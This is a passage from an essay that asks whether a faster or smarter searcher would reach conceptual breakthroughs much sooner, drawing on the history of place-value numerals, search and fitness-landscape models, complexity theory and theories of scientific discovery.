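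Archimedes was also naming numbers rather than calculating with them, so place value would not have made his argument about the sand any more convincing. Kruel could fairly reply that one of the ablest people in history thought hard about how to express numbers and built a system of recurring orders, yet did not notice that a more useful system was close to his own. But Archimedes stopped when he had solved his problem. The episode suggests that ability is not enough without a reason to look. It does not show what he would have found if he had been looking for a better way to calculate.

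### The counting board

Most people who calculated for a living in the ancient world had little reason to look for place-value notation, because they did not calculate in writing. World History Commons' *History of Pre-Modern Math* describes a counting board with lines for ones, tens and hundreds, and spaces between the lines for fives and fifties. To show 227, a clerk put two counters on the hundreds line, two on the tens line, one in the space for fives and two on the ones line.

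In Roman numerals this is CCXXVII, with one sign for each counter, so the clerk could copy the number between board and page without calculating. Herbert Bruderer, a historian of computing, notes in Communications of the ACM that people who use the Chinese, Japanese and Russian abacus calculate very fast, though multiplication and division are harder than addition. Chrisomalis told the interviewer Grace East that he knows of at least five attempts by modern scholars to work out how Romans might have calculated with written numerals. He considers the question settled, because the Romans used pebbles on a board.

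Place value therefore had to compete with a board and a notation that suited each other. Changing only the notation would have made the clerk's job slightly harder, because he would have had to turn seven counters into the digits 2, 2 and 7. To benefit, he would have had to give up the board as well, which required written methods, tables learned by heart and a cheap surface to write on. The Ur III reformers had made a similar change, but they had stronger reasons to.

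Chrisomalis told East that nobody in western Europe seems to have complained in writing about the inefficiency of Roman numerals until the late 17th century, long after other numerals had replaced them. The simplest explanation is that Roman numerals worked well enough. However, people also rarely complain about a tool when they have never seen a better one. If that is why nobody complained, the silence supports Kruel, because people lacked dissatisfaction, one of the most common clues that something could be improved.

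Lack of need is also a weaker explanation for Archimedes than for the clerks. He proved that π lies between 3 10⁄71 and 3 1⁄7 by calculating with polygons of up to 96 sides, which took a long series of divisions and square roots. An essay on the website experimentalmath.info (2010) calls this "a tour de force". A better way of doing arithmetic would have saved him time.

### How much was there to gain?

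How much time is less clear, because most comparisons set our numerals against Roman ones, and Archimedes was a Greek. Greeks used nine letters for 1 to 9, nine more for 10 to 90 and another nine for 100 to 900. They wrote 227 as σκζ and 205 as σε. For the numbers from 1 to 999, Greek numerals have 2.7 letters on average and ours have 2.9 digits, so Archimedes would have saved no space by switching. (Roman numerals, in the form that people learn today, average six signs.)

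The Greek system had other disadvantages. Its users had to learn 27 letters, and the letters hide the repetition that Matuschak considers so important. In Greek letters 2 + 3 = 5 is β + γ = ε, but 20 + 30 = 50 is κ + λ = ν, and nothing in the shapes of the letters connects the two sums.

Even Roman numerals are better for calculation than their reputation suggests. To add 227 and 205, one combines the signs of CCXXVII and CCV into CCCCXXVVII, then exchanges the two Vs for an X to get CCCCXXXII, or 432. Six such exchange rules, such as five Is for a V, are enough for any sum up to the thousands, whereas our method requires a child to memorise 45 sums of two digits.

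The length of Roman numerals matters in multiplication. To multiply XXVII by XV (27 by 15), one multiplies each of the five signs in the first number by each of the two in the second, then adds the ten products to get 405. Our notation requires four products. For two typical three-digit numbers, the Roman method requires almost 40 products, compared with nine in ours.

Schlimm and Neth (2008), in *Modeling Ancient and Modern Arithmetic Practices*, compared Roman and place-value numerals by programming models of written addition and multiplication in each. They concluded that the two are computationally similar, but that Roman numerals demand less memory from the person calculating and need more steps on the page, because there are more signs to process.

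The Romans calculated on a counting board, so a fourfold saving on written multiplication would have mattered less to them than to someone who multiplied all day in writing. Place value had other advantages over a board, which Danna (2021) lists in *Figuring Out*, a study of how the numerals spread in Europe. A merchant could handle large numbers, do without a separate device, write fractions in a standard way, and check a calculation without repeating all of it, because the working was still on the page. These advantages mostly helped people who kept records, trained apprentices and answered to partners, and a mathematician working alone would have gained less from them.

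The essay on experimentalmath.info argues for a much larger gain and cites the French essayist Montaigne, who admitted in 1588 that he could not do accounts with either pen or counters. This is poor evidence that the old methods were hard, since his failure with both more likely means that nobody had taught him arithmetic.

### Place value for fractions only

Greek astronomers took base-60 fractions from Babylonia too late for Archimedes to use them, but later mathematicians had them for centuries. Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century CE, gave the length of the year as 365 days, 14 sixtieths of a day and 48 sixtieths of a sixtieth. A Greek astronomer used both principles in this one number, writing the 365 additively, as τξε, and the fraction by position, as ιδ μη. Ptolemy also used a small circle that, as Manca notes, resembles a zero in some contexts.

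For more than 300 years, some very good mathematicians used place value for fractions but not for whole numbers. They had the idea but no good reason to extend it. The Greeks usually wrote a fraction as a sum of simpler ones, such as a half plus a fifth, which is hard to calculate with, so base-60 fractions saved a lot of work. Whole numbers were already short. Extending the astronomers' notation to them would have turned 365 into 6 5, meaning six sixties and five, which is no help to people who count in tens.

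The useful step was to separate the principle of position from base 60 and apply it to tens. This looks small to us, but nobody in Alexandria is known to have done it. People often use two systems together without being bothered by the inconsistency. In his interview with The MIT Press Reader, Chrisomalis gives the example of "1.2 million", which combines digits with a word. We also still count minutes and seconds in sixties but write fractions of a second as decimals.

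This case is awkward for the strong version of Kruel's argument, that great ideas lie beyond a conceptual horizon. The central idea was already in daily use, and anyone who had wondered what else it could be used for would have been close to a discovery. The case is also awkward for his critics, because nobody seems to have wondered, even though these were some of the most intelligent people of their time.

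### Four centuries of adoption in Europe

Western Europeans didn't have to invent the notation. According to Conti's *Chiffres arabes et logiques administratives* (2023), the numerals reached them in the tenth century, through Muslim Spain and the writings of Gerbert of Aurillac, who later became pope. In 1202 Leonardo of Pisa, known as Fibonacci, published the *Liber Abaci*, a thorough Latin account of the numerals and their arithmetic, including commercial problems. Anyone who could read Latin and get a copy could now learn place value.

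Progress after that was slow. *Why Learning Numbers Was So Hard in Medieval Europe* (2016) reports a survey by the historian Crossley of 1,398 manuscripts from 1200 to 1500. Danna compiled a database of 1,280 practical arithmetic texts that use the new numerals, from Fibonacci's book to 1600.

| Century | Crossley: manuscripts with the new numerals | Danna: arithmetic texts |
|---|---|---|
| 13th | 7% | 4 |
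| 14th | 17% | 41 |
| 15th | 47% | 225 |
| 16th | not covered | 1,009 |

The second column probably exaggerates the growth, because printing accounts for much of the last jump and early manuscripts are more likely to have been lost. Both surveys still show that for at least two centuries after Fibonacci, only a minority used the numerals.

The first Europeans to adopt place-value numerals on any scale were merchant-bankers in Tuscany. Danna attributes this to the way they did business. In the 13th century they stopped travelling with their goods and began to manage their trade by letter, so they already had to be literate. They also had to convert between many currencies, weights and measures, and to do it precisely, because they profited from small differences in exchange rates. A manual by the Florentine teacher Paolo dell'Abaco, from about 1339, has a typical problem. A mark of silver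 costs 75 soldi in Avignon, where it weighs 8 ounces, but the same silver weighs 8¼ ounces in Genoa. To find the price per 8-ounce mark at which he breaks even in Genoa, the merchant multiplies 75 by 8 and divides by 8¼, which gives 72 soldi and 8 8⁄11 denari, with 12 denari to the soldo.

Schools opened to meet the demand. Their earliest surviving manual dates from about 1290, and Florence eventually had more than 20 "abacus schools", where boys of about 11 to 13 learned the new arithmetic. (The name is misleading, since the manuals hardly ever mention a counting board.) The numerals spread north from Italy. Danna (2026), in *The Craft of Indo-Arabic Numerals*, finds that they took nearly three centuries to become established in northern Europe, and that they passed overland from one group of practitioners to the next rather than along the sea routes.

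Places with less need for place value took longer to adopt it. According to a passage from the book quoted in the Asian Review of Books, base ten was a poor fit for European money, in which 12 denarii made a solidus and 20 solidi made a libra. Italian merchants put up with this because nearly every city had its own units. England had a single silver coinage, and the new numerals began to appear in private accounts there only in the 1590s. The ports of the Hanseatic League, a northern trading alliance, were also late, although they were rich and commercially advanced. Gdansk, Lübeck and Hamburg printed their first manuals between 1538 and 1549. Danna suggests that their merchants may have been reluctant to adopt foreign techniques, or southern merchants may have kept those techniques to themselves.

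### Was there resistance?

*Medieval Europe’s satanic ciphers* (2020) traces the origins of the story that superstition delayed the adoption of the numerals, and concludes that it is false or unsubstantiated at nearly every level, including the claim that the Church banned them. Popular histories often repeat the story. The essay on experimentalmath.info, for example, attributes the delay partly to a belief that the numerals were "diabolical".

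Florence did restrict the new numerals, but only narrowly. The statutes of the money-changers' guild, dating from 1299 to 1316, forbade members to write in their account books with the new numerals (*per abbacum*). Conti describes the rule as binding the city's money-changers and lenders in their bookkeeping. It did not apply to other trades, and its wording concerns what a member wrote in his book, not how he calculated it. The guild's motive is uncertain, but fear of fraud is plausible, since changing a 0 into a 6 is easier than altering a Roman numeral.

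Conti's study of Bologna's tax records, in 60 registers from 1347 to 1434, illustrates how officials chose between the notations. In a treasury register of 1347, one official wrote each page's total in Roman numerals and another, probably an auditor, added totals in the new numerals, which kept the two sets of figures apart. In 1365 a notary adopted only the zero and wrote all other amounts in Roman numerals. His page had columns for lire, soldi and denari, and when a payment included no soldi, for example, he put a 0 in that column so that whoever added up the page on a board would not mistake one column for another. By about 1390 some officials' working notebooks used almost only the new numerals, while many registers intended for the city's archive still used Roman ones.

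These people saw the merits of place value and used it for rough work, but they kept the familiar notation for documents that others would have to read. This fits Chrisomalis's argument that people use numerals mainly to communicate and only secondarily to compute. He told The MIT Press Reader that anyone who adopts a rare notation is at a disadvantage because fewer people can read it. He attributes the decline of Roman numerals in the 15th and 16th centuries to printing, wider literacy and the growth of trade. Once those conditions were in place, he says, the change was fast enough for some people to see it within their lifetimes. No ruler ordered the change. The Arab British Centre's *Numerals and Their Alternatives in the Middle East and Europe* notes that older notations also survived for centuries in the Middle East and South Asia, so Europeans were not unusually stubborn.

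Chrisomalis's argument explains why a notation spreads, but not why nobody invents it. Archimedes could have used any signs he liked in his rough work, even if nobody else used them.

### Three delays

A notation comes into general use only after somebody has the idea, somebody recognizes its value, and other people adopt it. Each step can take centuries, and the steps are hard to tell apart in the ancient evidence. The European evidence is more informative because Europe imported the idea. Recognition and adoption therefore took up all of the roughly 400 years between the *Liber Abaci* and the general use of the numerals. Adoption took most of that time, since Tuscan merchants had recognized the numerals' value by about 1290.

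This weakens the inference from Laplace's remark. If a society can take four centuries to adopt a notation already explained in a book, then the absence of place value from Greek accounts and treatises is weak evidence that it was hard to think of. Somebody may even have thought of it and left no trace, since we know of the experiment at Mari only because its scribes wrote on clay.

Greater intelligence would affect the three delays very differently. Its effect on the first depends largely on the kind of intelligence. An Archimedes who thought a million times faster would have finished the *Sand Reckoner* in minutes and had the same reason to stop there. Given thousands of subjective years, he might well have eventually examined his own tools, but we can't tell from the history how soon. He would have needed less luck and less time if he had been quicker to question whether his notation was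 helping him.

Intelligence should help most with the second delay. A Greek astronomer already had the principle of position and signs for 1 to 9. If he had thought of testing them together, he could have worked some sums in the old notation and the new and counted the steps in an afternoon. But whether the new notation was worth adopting depended on circumstances. A Roman clerk with a good counting board and no cheap paper might reasonably have decided that it wasn't worth the trouble.

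The third delay depends on teachers, printers, pupils and customers, and a cleverer inventor can do little about it beyond writing a better textbook. It affects how soon a discovery changes a whole society, but matters much less to a searcher who wants to use one discovery to make the next. If Archimedes had thought of place value, he could have calculated with it from that day, even if nobody else in Syracuse ever learned how.

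## When does a better searcher find something much sooner?

If Archimedes had thought a million times faster, he might have gained a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how much he could learn from each failed attempt. A guessing game shows why. Somebody writes down a string of 40 binary digits, and a searcher has to find it. There are 2⁴⁰ possible strings, or about 1.1 trillion.

In the hardest version, the searcher learns only whether a guess is right. A wrong guess rules out one string and reveals nothing about the others, so the order of her guesses doesn't matter. However clever she is, she needs (2⁴⁰ + 1)/2 tries on average, or about 5.5 × 10¹¹, which would take some 17,000 years at one try a second. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) call this kind of problem a needle in a haystack.

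Now suppose the searcher learns how many digits of each guess are right. She starts with 40 zeros, changes the first digit to 1 and compares the counts. If the count rises she keeps the change, and if it falls she reverses it. She does the same with each remaining digit and has the whole string after about 40 tries.

A cleverer searcher changes two digits at once. Half the time the count goes up or down by two, which settles both digits in one try. Otherwise she needs one more try for that pair, so she averages about 30 tries instead of 40. Cleverness didn't help at all in the blind version, and here it saves a quarter of the tries. That is a small gain compared with the count, which had already made the search about 14 billion times shorter.

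### Speed and clues

Searching faster divides the time by a constant. A searcher a million times faster finishes the blind search in about six days instead of 17,000 years. But adding 20 digits to the string multiplies the number of possible strings by about a million, so the blind search takes her about 17,000 years again. An ordinary searcher guided by the count would need only 20 more seconds for the longer string.

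Whether Kruel's doubt about the accelerated Babylonian is justified depends on how many choices the discovery required and whether there were clues to them. Suppose finding place value meant getting 40 yes-or-no choices right with no clues. A mathematician who could normally make one try per second would need about six days if sped up a million times. With 60 such choices, he would need about 18,000 years. If he had a clue to each choice, he would hardly need the extra speed.

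A better representation of the problem can also shrink the search space. Suppose the searcher realises that the string must read the same backwards as forwards. Only 20 digits are then free, which leaves about a million strings and an average search of six days at the ordinary speed. Without this realisation, the searcher would need to be a million times faster to finish in the same time.

Clues can also be partial. Suppose the string consists of blocks and the searcher learns how many blocks are completely right, so that she can look for one block at a time:

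| What each guess reveals | Average tries | Time at one try a second |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole string is right | 5.5 × 10¹¹ | 17,000 years |
| How many of two 20-digit blocks are right | About 1 million | 12 days |
| How many of four 10-digit blocks are right | About 2,000 | 34 minutes |
| How many digits are right | About 40 | 40 seconds |

Even a single clue halfway along cuts the search from 17,000 years to 12 days. Kruel's argument therefore holds only if there are almost no clues, or if the remaining stretches without any are very long.

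The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt argued that a superintelligent program would be very hard to find because blind search is hopeless. He imagined a library of all possible computer programs up to 10²⁰ characters long, as Häggström (2015) explains in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*. Some of these programs are presumably more intelligent than any human, but they are so rare that nobody could find one by trying programs in turn. Häggström replied that if the library had no structure, nobody could write useful programs at all. Husfeldt had admitted that natural selection reached the human brain by small improvements, but he thought nobody knows how to recognise such a path or follow it efficiently. Häggström was more hopeful, partly because human designers can also make large deliberate changes, or "macro-moves", while evolution has to proceed step by step.

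### Smooth and rugged landscapes

Biologists often picture this kind of search as a walk over a landscape. Each string is a place, its score is the height of the ground, and its neighbours are the strings that differ from it in one digit. A hill climber moves to a higher neighbour whenever there is one. The search with the count climbs a single smooth hill.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman devised the NK model, in which one can set how rugged the landscape is. Each of the N digits has a score between 0 and 1, and the height is the average of these scores. A digit's score depends on its own value and the values of K other digits, and is drawn at random for each combination of those values.

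If K is 0, each digit has a best value regardless of the others, so there is only one peak. A climber starting from a random string reaches it in about N/2 improvements, according to *Where are Bottlenecks in NK Fitness Landscapes?* (2007). For 40 digits that is about 20 improvements, because about half the digits are right at the start.

At the other extreme, K is 39 and each digit's contribution depends on all the others. Changing one digit redraws every contribution, so the heights of neighbouring strings are unrelated. A string is a local peak if it is higher than all 40 of its neighbours, and the chance of that is 1 in 41. By the formula in *Percolation and lack of self-averaging in a frustrated evolutionary model*, there are on average 2⁴⁰/41 such peaks, or about 27 billion. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* explains that each upward step roughly halves the number of higher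 neighbours. A climber therefore typically gets stuck after about five steps, almost certainly below the highest peak.

Most interesting cases lie between these extremes. *Novelty Search Promotes Antigenic Diversity in Microbial Pathogens* reports simulations in which populations of 100 ten-digit strings evolved on landscapes of every ruggedness from K = 0 to K = 9. Even at K = 2, the landscape had eight peaks among its 1,024 strings. Populations that evolved towards higher scores did well on the smoother landscapes and considerably worse on the rugged ones.

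A stuck searcher can sometimes escape by accepting a step downhill or by looking more than one step away. Kruel granted that intelligence can jump fitness gaps, and we can calculate how much speed alone would help. A string of 40 binary digits has 40 neighbours one change away, 780 two changes away and 9,880 three changes away. In the 40 seconds that an ordinary searcher takes to test every single change, a searcher one million times faster can test every combination of up to seven changes. Combinations of eight would take her another 77 seconds, and the time needed for each larger size keeps rising steeply up to combinations of 20.

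A millionfold gain in speed makes narrow gaps trivial to cross, but on longer strings the widest gaps remain out of practical reach. Ur III administrators crossed what was probably quite a narrow gap when they introduced place value and the tables that made it useful. A searcher who understands why the parts depend on one another can cross much wider gaps because she can ignore most of the combinations.

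### Is there a best way to search?

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved a result that seems to support Kruel. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, they showed that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, as long as none repeats a guess. On this average, a climber who always goes downhill finds the highest point as quickly as one who always goes uphill. A method that beats random guessing on some problems must therefore do worse on others.

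For example, there are four strings of two binary digits, and if each can score 0 or 1, there are 16 possible problems. Suppose a searcher has tried two strings and found that one scores 0 and the other 1. Four of the 16 problems fit these results. Each untried string scores 1 in exactly two of those four, so she has no reason to prefer either. The same is true for any number of strings, because every combination of scores for the untried strings appears equally often among the problems that fit her results.

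If discovery were like this, intelligence would be useless for everything, including the small improvements that Kruel said it could find. So he can't rely on the theorem alone. He also needs a reason why conceptual revolutions, in particular, resemble problems drawn evenly from all possible problems.

The usual reply to the No Free Lunch theorem is that real problems are not drawn evenly. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that nobody should read the theorem as claiming that they are. A method's success depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. But people who give this reply often omit his warning that knowing real problems are unevenly distributed does not tell anyone which method suits them, and that every method does badly on some uneven distributions.

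Data from real problems compress easily, unlike nearly all random data. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a given set of data. The chance that a random string has a description even 20 binary digits shorter than itself is less than 1 in 500,000. Goldblum and colleagues also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for pictures. The networks still found usable patterns, which suggests that very different subjects share some structure.

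This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that learning from experience is impossible, but a weaker one to Kruel. Everitt and colleagues proved that if simple problems are more likely than complicated ones, a searcher can beat random search, but the expected number of tries still grows in proportion to the size of the space. This is because a needle in a haystack is a simple problem. A full description only has to state that there is a needle and give its position, which takes 40 digits in the guessing game. A world can therefore be orderly and easy to predict, and still contain things that are very hard to find.

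Everitt and colleagues caution against reading too much into this, because the constant in their proof may be extremely small, which would leave room for large differences between searchers. Still, Kruel's critics have to show that particular discoveries had clues leading to them, because pointing out that the universe follows simple laws doesn't answer him.

### The searchlight as a formula

Kruel also claimed that discoveries get farther apart. His searchlight metaphor in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* can easily be turned into a formula. Suppose each discovery multiplies the searcher's reach by *a* and the distance to the next discovery by *b*. If difficulty is distance divided by reach, then after *n* discoveries it has changed by a factor of (*b*/*a*)ⁿ.

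In the table's first case, reach grows by half at each step and distance grows by a fifth. The second case swaps these rates. Both cases assume that the first discovery takes a year and that time is proportional to difficulty.

| | *a* = 1.5, *b* = 1.2 | *a* = 1.2, *b* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| *b*/*a* | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Difficulty after ten steps, compared with the start | 0.11 | 9.3 |
| Time for the first ten discoveries | 4.5 years | 33 years |
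| Time for the eleventh | 39 days | 9.3 years |

When *a* is larger than *b*, the waiting times shrink so quickly that any number of discoveries fits into five years. This is the simplest form of the intelligence explosion. When *b* is larger, discoveries never stop, but each wait is a quarter longer than the last.

Kruel's condition for an explosion was that reach must grow much faster than distance. Strictly speaking, *a* only has to be larger than *b* and stay larger, but his condition makes sense if an explosion also has to be fast. If *a* is 1.21 and *b* is 1.2, the waits still add up to a finite total, but that total is 121 years, which is too long to call an explosion.

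*Why AI may not foom*, an essay on LessWrong, reaches the same threshold by a different argument. It sorts improvements to an AI into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of the AI's software. If each tier takes twice as much work as the one before, the software keeps doubling at a steady pace. If the work grows more slowly than that, progress speeds up, and if it grows faster, progress slows down. The essay also gives a reason why *a* may be smaller than it seems. A programmer who spends 5% of her time looking through code gains only about 5% from a tool that makes this instantaneous. To become ten times faster, she would have to improve nearly every part of her work.

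One could measure *a* by giving the same unsolved problems to searchers before and after an improvement, such as successive AI models, and comparing how long they take. One could measure *b* by keeping the searcher the same and seeing how much longer each discovery takes than the previous one. We can't separate the two values using history, because people became more numerous and better equipped at the same time as the problems changed. Records of research effort can at best give a rough idea of the ratio, and the history of numerals has too few steps even for that.

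We also have no reason to expect *a* and *b* to stay constant, and *b* depends on whether there are clues. Suppose each discovery lies one binary digit deeper than the last. The work doubles each time for a blind searcher, so *b* is 2, but a searcher who learns how many digits are right needs only one more try for the next discovery. If Kruel is wrong about the missing signposts, it matters much less whether he is right about the growing distances.

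### The objection from computational complexity

In 2011, a reader of Kruel's essay raised a more technical obstacle to self-improving AI. Such an AI would have to design better circuits and manage memory more efficiently. Designing circuits involves versions of the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of places. Managing memory involves graph colouring, labelling the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same label. Both problems are NP-hard. The reader argued that if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, self-improvement might soon run into diminishing returns.

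P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of such problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) gives the example of sudoku, which can take a long time to fill in but only seconds to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, in which case no NP-hard problem has a fast method.

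Like a sudoku solution, the hidden string is quick to check and slow to find. But the person guessing the string has only the answers to their guesses, whereas a sudoku player can see the rules the solution has to satisfy and reason from them. Whether P equals NP is in effect the question of whether such reasoning can always replace a long search.

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. Typical cases may be easy, or the cases that come up in practice may have enough regularity to help. Kauffman's NK model illustrates the difference between worst and typical cases. In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Kaznatcheev (2013) proved that when K is 2 or more, some landscapes have starting points from which every climb takes exponentially many steps. A climber starting there may not reach even a low peak in a reasonable time. But experiments in *An Analysis of Phase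 Transition in NK Landscapes* (2011) suggest that randomly drawn landscapes are easy to solve, even in the region where one would expect the hardest cases.

Engineers also seldom need the best possible circuit. Settling for a good one helps, but worst-case guarantees are hard to get for approximate answers too. In October 2026, Aaronson (2026) described how specialists had studied OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for some NP-hard problems, guaranteeing an answer within a certain percentage of the best is also NP-hard. However, Aaronson mentions in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026) that OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed for a standard NP-hard problem must grow exponentially, as it does in blind search. The time can therefore grow more slowly than most specialists had assumed, though still too fast to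 be practical.

P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, but on 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of an algebraic counterpart, known as VP versus VNP. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains it with two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. They differ only in some plus and minus signs, but there is an efficient method for the determinant, and the proofs establish that no similarly efficient method exists for the permanent. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out that this does not prove that P and NP differ, but Aaronson now feels that such a proof may not be far away.

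Settling whether P equals NP would change less in practice than one might expect. If they are equal, the proof might not contain a method fast enough to use, as Axios notes. If they differ, the proof would confirm what circuit designers have assumed for decades while making enormous progress. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow argues in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people hoped to get from P = NP, while encryption remains unbroken.

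A sceptic could reply that designing a mind is harder than designing a circuit. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* examines several theories of how minds cope with decisions too hard to calculate. According to three of them, thinking is easy only because evolution has already adapted the mind to its environment, and the paper proves that no efficient method can reliably produce that adaptation. According to a fourth, evolution only has to select general problem-solving ability, and this selection is tractable. These results again concern guarantees over all cases.

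Complexity theory thus gives good reason to doubt that any AI could design the best possible successor, but much less reason to doubt that it could design a better one. The theory is also of little help in understanding conceptual revolutions, because an NP-hard problem is already stated and has a test for the right answer.

### Would a half-way notation have helped?

Place value would have been a needle in a haystack only if every intermediate notation was no better than the additive one. One can check this with the 27 Greek numeral letters. Suppose a Greek clerk replaced the letters for tens with the letters for 1 to 9, so that 227 changed from σκζ (200, 20, 7) to σβζ (200, 2, 7). Scribes in Orissa did much the same when they wrote 137 as 100 3 7.

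The clerk's pupils would have had nine fewer letters to learn. They would also have had fewer sums to memorise, because β + γ = ε would cover 20 + 30 = 50 as well as 2 + 3 = 5. But 205 and 250 would both be written σε, unless the clerk also introduced a sign for an empty place. The table gives counts of these effects for the numbers from 1 to 999.

| Notation | Signs to learn | Sums to memorise, at most | Numbers that share a spelling with another |
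|---|---|---|---|
| Greek letters | 27 | 135 | 0 |
| Tens letters dropped | 18 | 90 | 180 |
| Tens letters dropped, placeholder added | 19 | 90 | 0 |
| Tens and hundreds letters dropped | 9 | 45 | 270 |
| Full place value with placeholder | 10 | 45 | 0 |

Each step on the path is an improvement if we count only signs and sums. The ambiguity is a temporary setback, and the clerk could have avoided it by making two changes together. Checking pairs of changes takes longer than checking single ones, but in the 40-digit game it means 780 tests instead of 40, which is still manageable. Some people could also have tolerated the ambiguity, as Babylonian scribes did for centuries because they usually knew what size of answer to expect.

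The scribes at Mari had an even easier first step. Writing 476 as 4 70 6 saved them a sign, and a reader who knew the custom could hardly mistake the number for another. So half-way notations had benefits, and the search was much closer to the guessing game with a count than to the blind version.

But the clerk would hardly have noticed those benefits. He had learned his 27 letters as a boy, and σβζ is no shorter than σκζ. If he calculated on a counting board, he had no use for the memorised sums either. The new notation mainly helped future pupils and people who calculated in writing, so a clerk who tried it for a day would probably have concluded that it was slightly worse. To see that it was a step towards something better, he would have had to compare how long beginners took to learn each notation, or count the steps in a written calculation. Either test was possible in Archimedes' time.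 A searcher who ran them would not have needed luck or a millionfold gain in speed, as long as she thought of the notation as something she could change.

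## Can a new concept be reached by search at all?

A Greek clerk who had already written 227 as σβζ could have tried the new notation on a few pupils. But someone searching for a new concept may not know what would count as success, and so may fail to recognise it. Plato described this problem in the *Meno*, written in the early fourth century BCE. Meno asks Socrates how he can look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognise it if he came across it.

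Socrates responds by questioning a slave boy about a square with sides of 2 feet and an area of 4 square feet. He asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy tries 4 feet, which gives 16 square feet, and then 3 feet, which gives 9. Socrates draws the diagonal of the original square, and the boy sees that a square built on it has an area of 8.

The boy could count the square feet in each drawing, so he could reject his own guesses and accept the diagonal, although he had not considered that kind of answer (no whole number or fraction of feet gives its exact length). This test is a simpler explanation than Socrates' conclusion that the boy's soul knew geometry before he was born. But the test did not help the boy think of the diagonal, which Socrates had to supply.

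### Discovery as problem solving

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, answered Meno's question in much the same way in the 1970s. He argued that a searcher needs a way to test candidates but doesn't need a description of the right one. Someone trying to refute Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, would recognise a counterexample without knowing beforehand where to find it.

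Simon thought scientific discovery was ordinary problem solving and needed no special creative faculty. Scientists generate candidate solutions and test them, guided by heuristics such as working backwards from the goal or borrowing the solution to a similar problem. In his view, the problem in a scientific revolution is less clearly defined and the heuristics are weaker, so the search takes longer. Kruel also expected long searches, but he thought heuristics gave no help with the largest discoveries.

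Simon, Pat Langley and their colleagues supported this view with a series of programs called BACON, begun in the late 1970s. The simplest version took a table of measurements and looked for a combination of them that stayed constant. If two quantities rose together, it tried dividing one by the other. If one rose as the other fell, it tried multiplying them. These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun (*D*, in units of the Earth's distance) to the length of its year (*P*, in Earth years):

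| Quantity | Mercury | Earth | Jupiter | What the heuristics suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *D* | 0.387 | 1 | 5.20 | |
| *P* | 0.241 | 1 | 11.86 | Rises with *D*, so divide |
| *D*/*P* | 1.61 | 1 | 0.44 | Falls as *D* rises, so multiply by *D* |
| *D*²/*P* | 0.62 | 1 | 2.28 | Rises as *D*/*P* falls, so multiply by *D*/*P* |
| *D*³/*P*² | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | Constant, so report a law |

A later version could introduce quantities that were missing from its data. Given the currents that several batteries produced in several wires, it assigned each wire a number corresponding to what physicists call conductance. This was a new concept in a modest sense, and the program kept it because it made the law simple.

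Chalmers, French and Hofstadter objected in 1992 that the programmers had done the hard part by giving BACON only the relevant quantities, in a convenient form. An experiment that Qin and Simon published in 1990 supports the objection, although they saw it as evidence that discovery is ordinary. They gave 14 people the two columns of numbers without saying what they meant, and four found Kepler's third law. Kepler himself had been looking for patterns in the planets' orbits for more than 20 years when he found it in 1618, so much of his difficulty must have been in knowing which two columns to compare. For place value, the equivalent difficulty was realising that the notation was the thing to change.

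### Blind variation

Simon's heuristics must also have come from somewhere. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that all knowledge ultimately comes from blind variation and selective retention, which means producing candidates without knowing which will work and keeping the ones that do. Gary Cziko's *Without Miracles* quotes Campbell's claim that this process is "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge".

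Campbell accepted that people take shortcuts, but thought every shortcut was knowledge that people, or natural selection, had acquired earlier by trial and error. In the summary on the Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, variation is blind "at the lowest level", which leaves room for guidance higher up. Blind variation can also be systematic rather than random, as when a radar beam sweeps the sky, covering every direction in turn whether or not an aircraft is there.

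The theory's most prominent advocate in psychology, Dean Keith Simonton, had earlier equated blind with random. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, calls that change to Campbell's theory unwarranted and proposes a formula for how creative an idea is:

*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

Here *p* is the probability that the person thinks of the idea straight away, *u* is how useful the idea turns out to be, and *v* is how much the person already knew about its usefulness. All three range from 0 to 1. An unusual idea (*p* = 0.1) that works well (*u* = 0.9) and that its creator half expected to work (*v* = 0.5) scores about 0.4. Solving a quadratic equation with the standard formula scores 0, because a mathematician thinks of the formula at once and knows it will work. Only a lucky find that nobody expected, with *p* and *v* both at 0, can score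 1.

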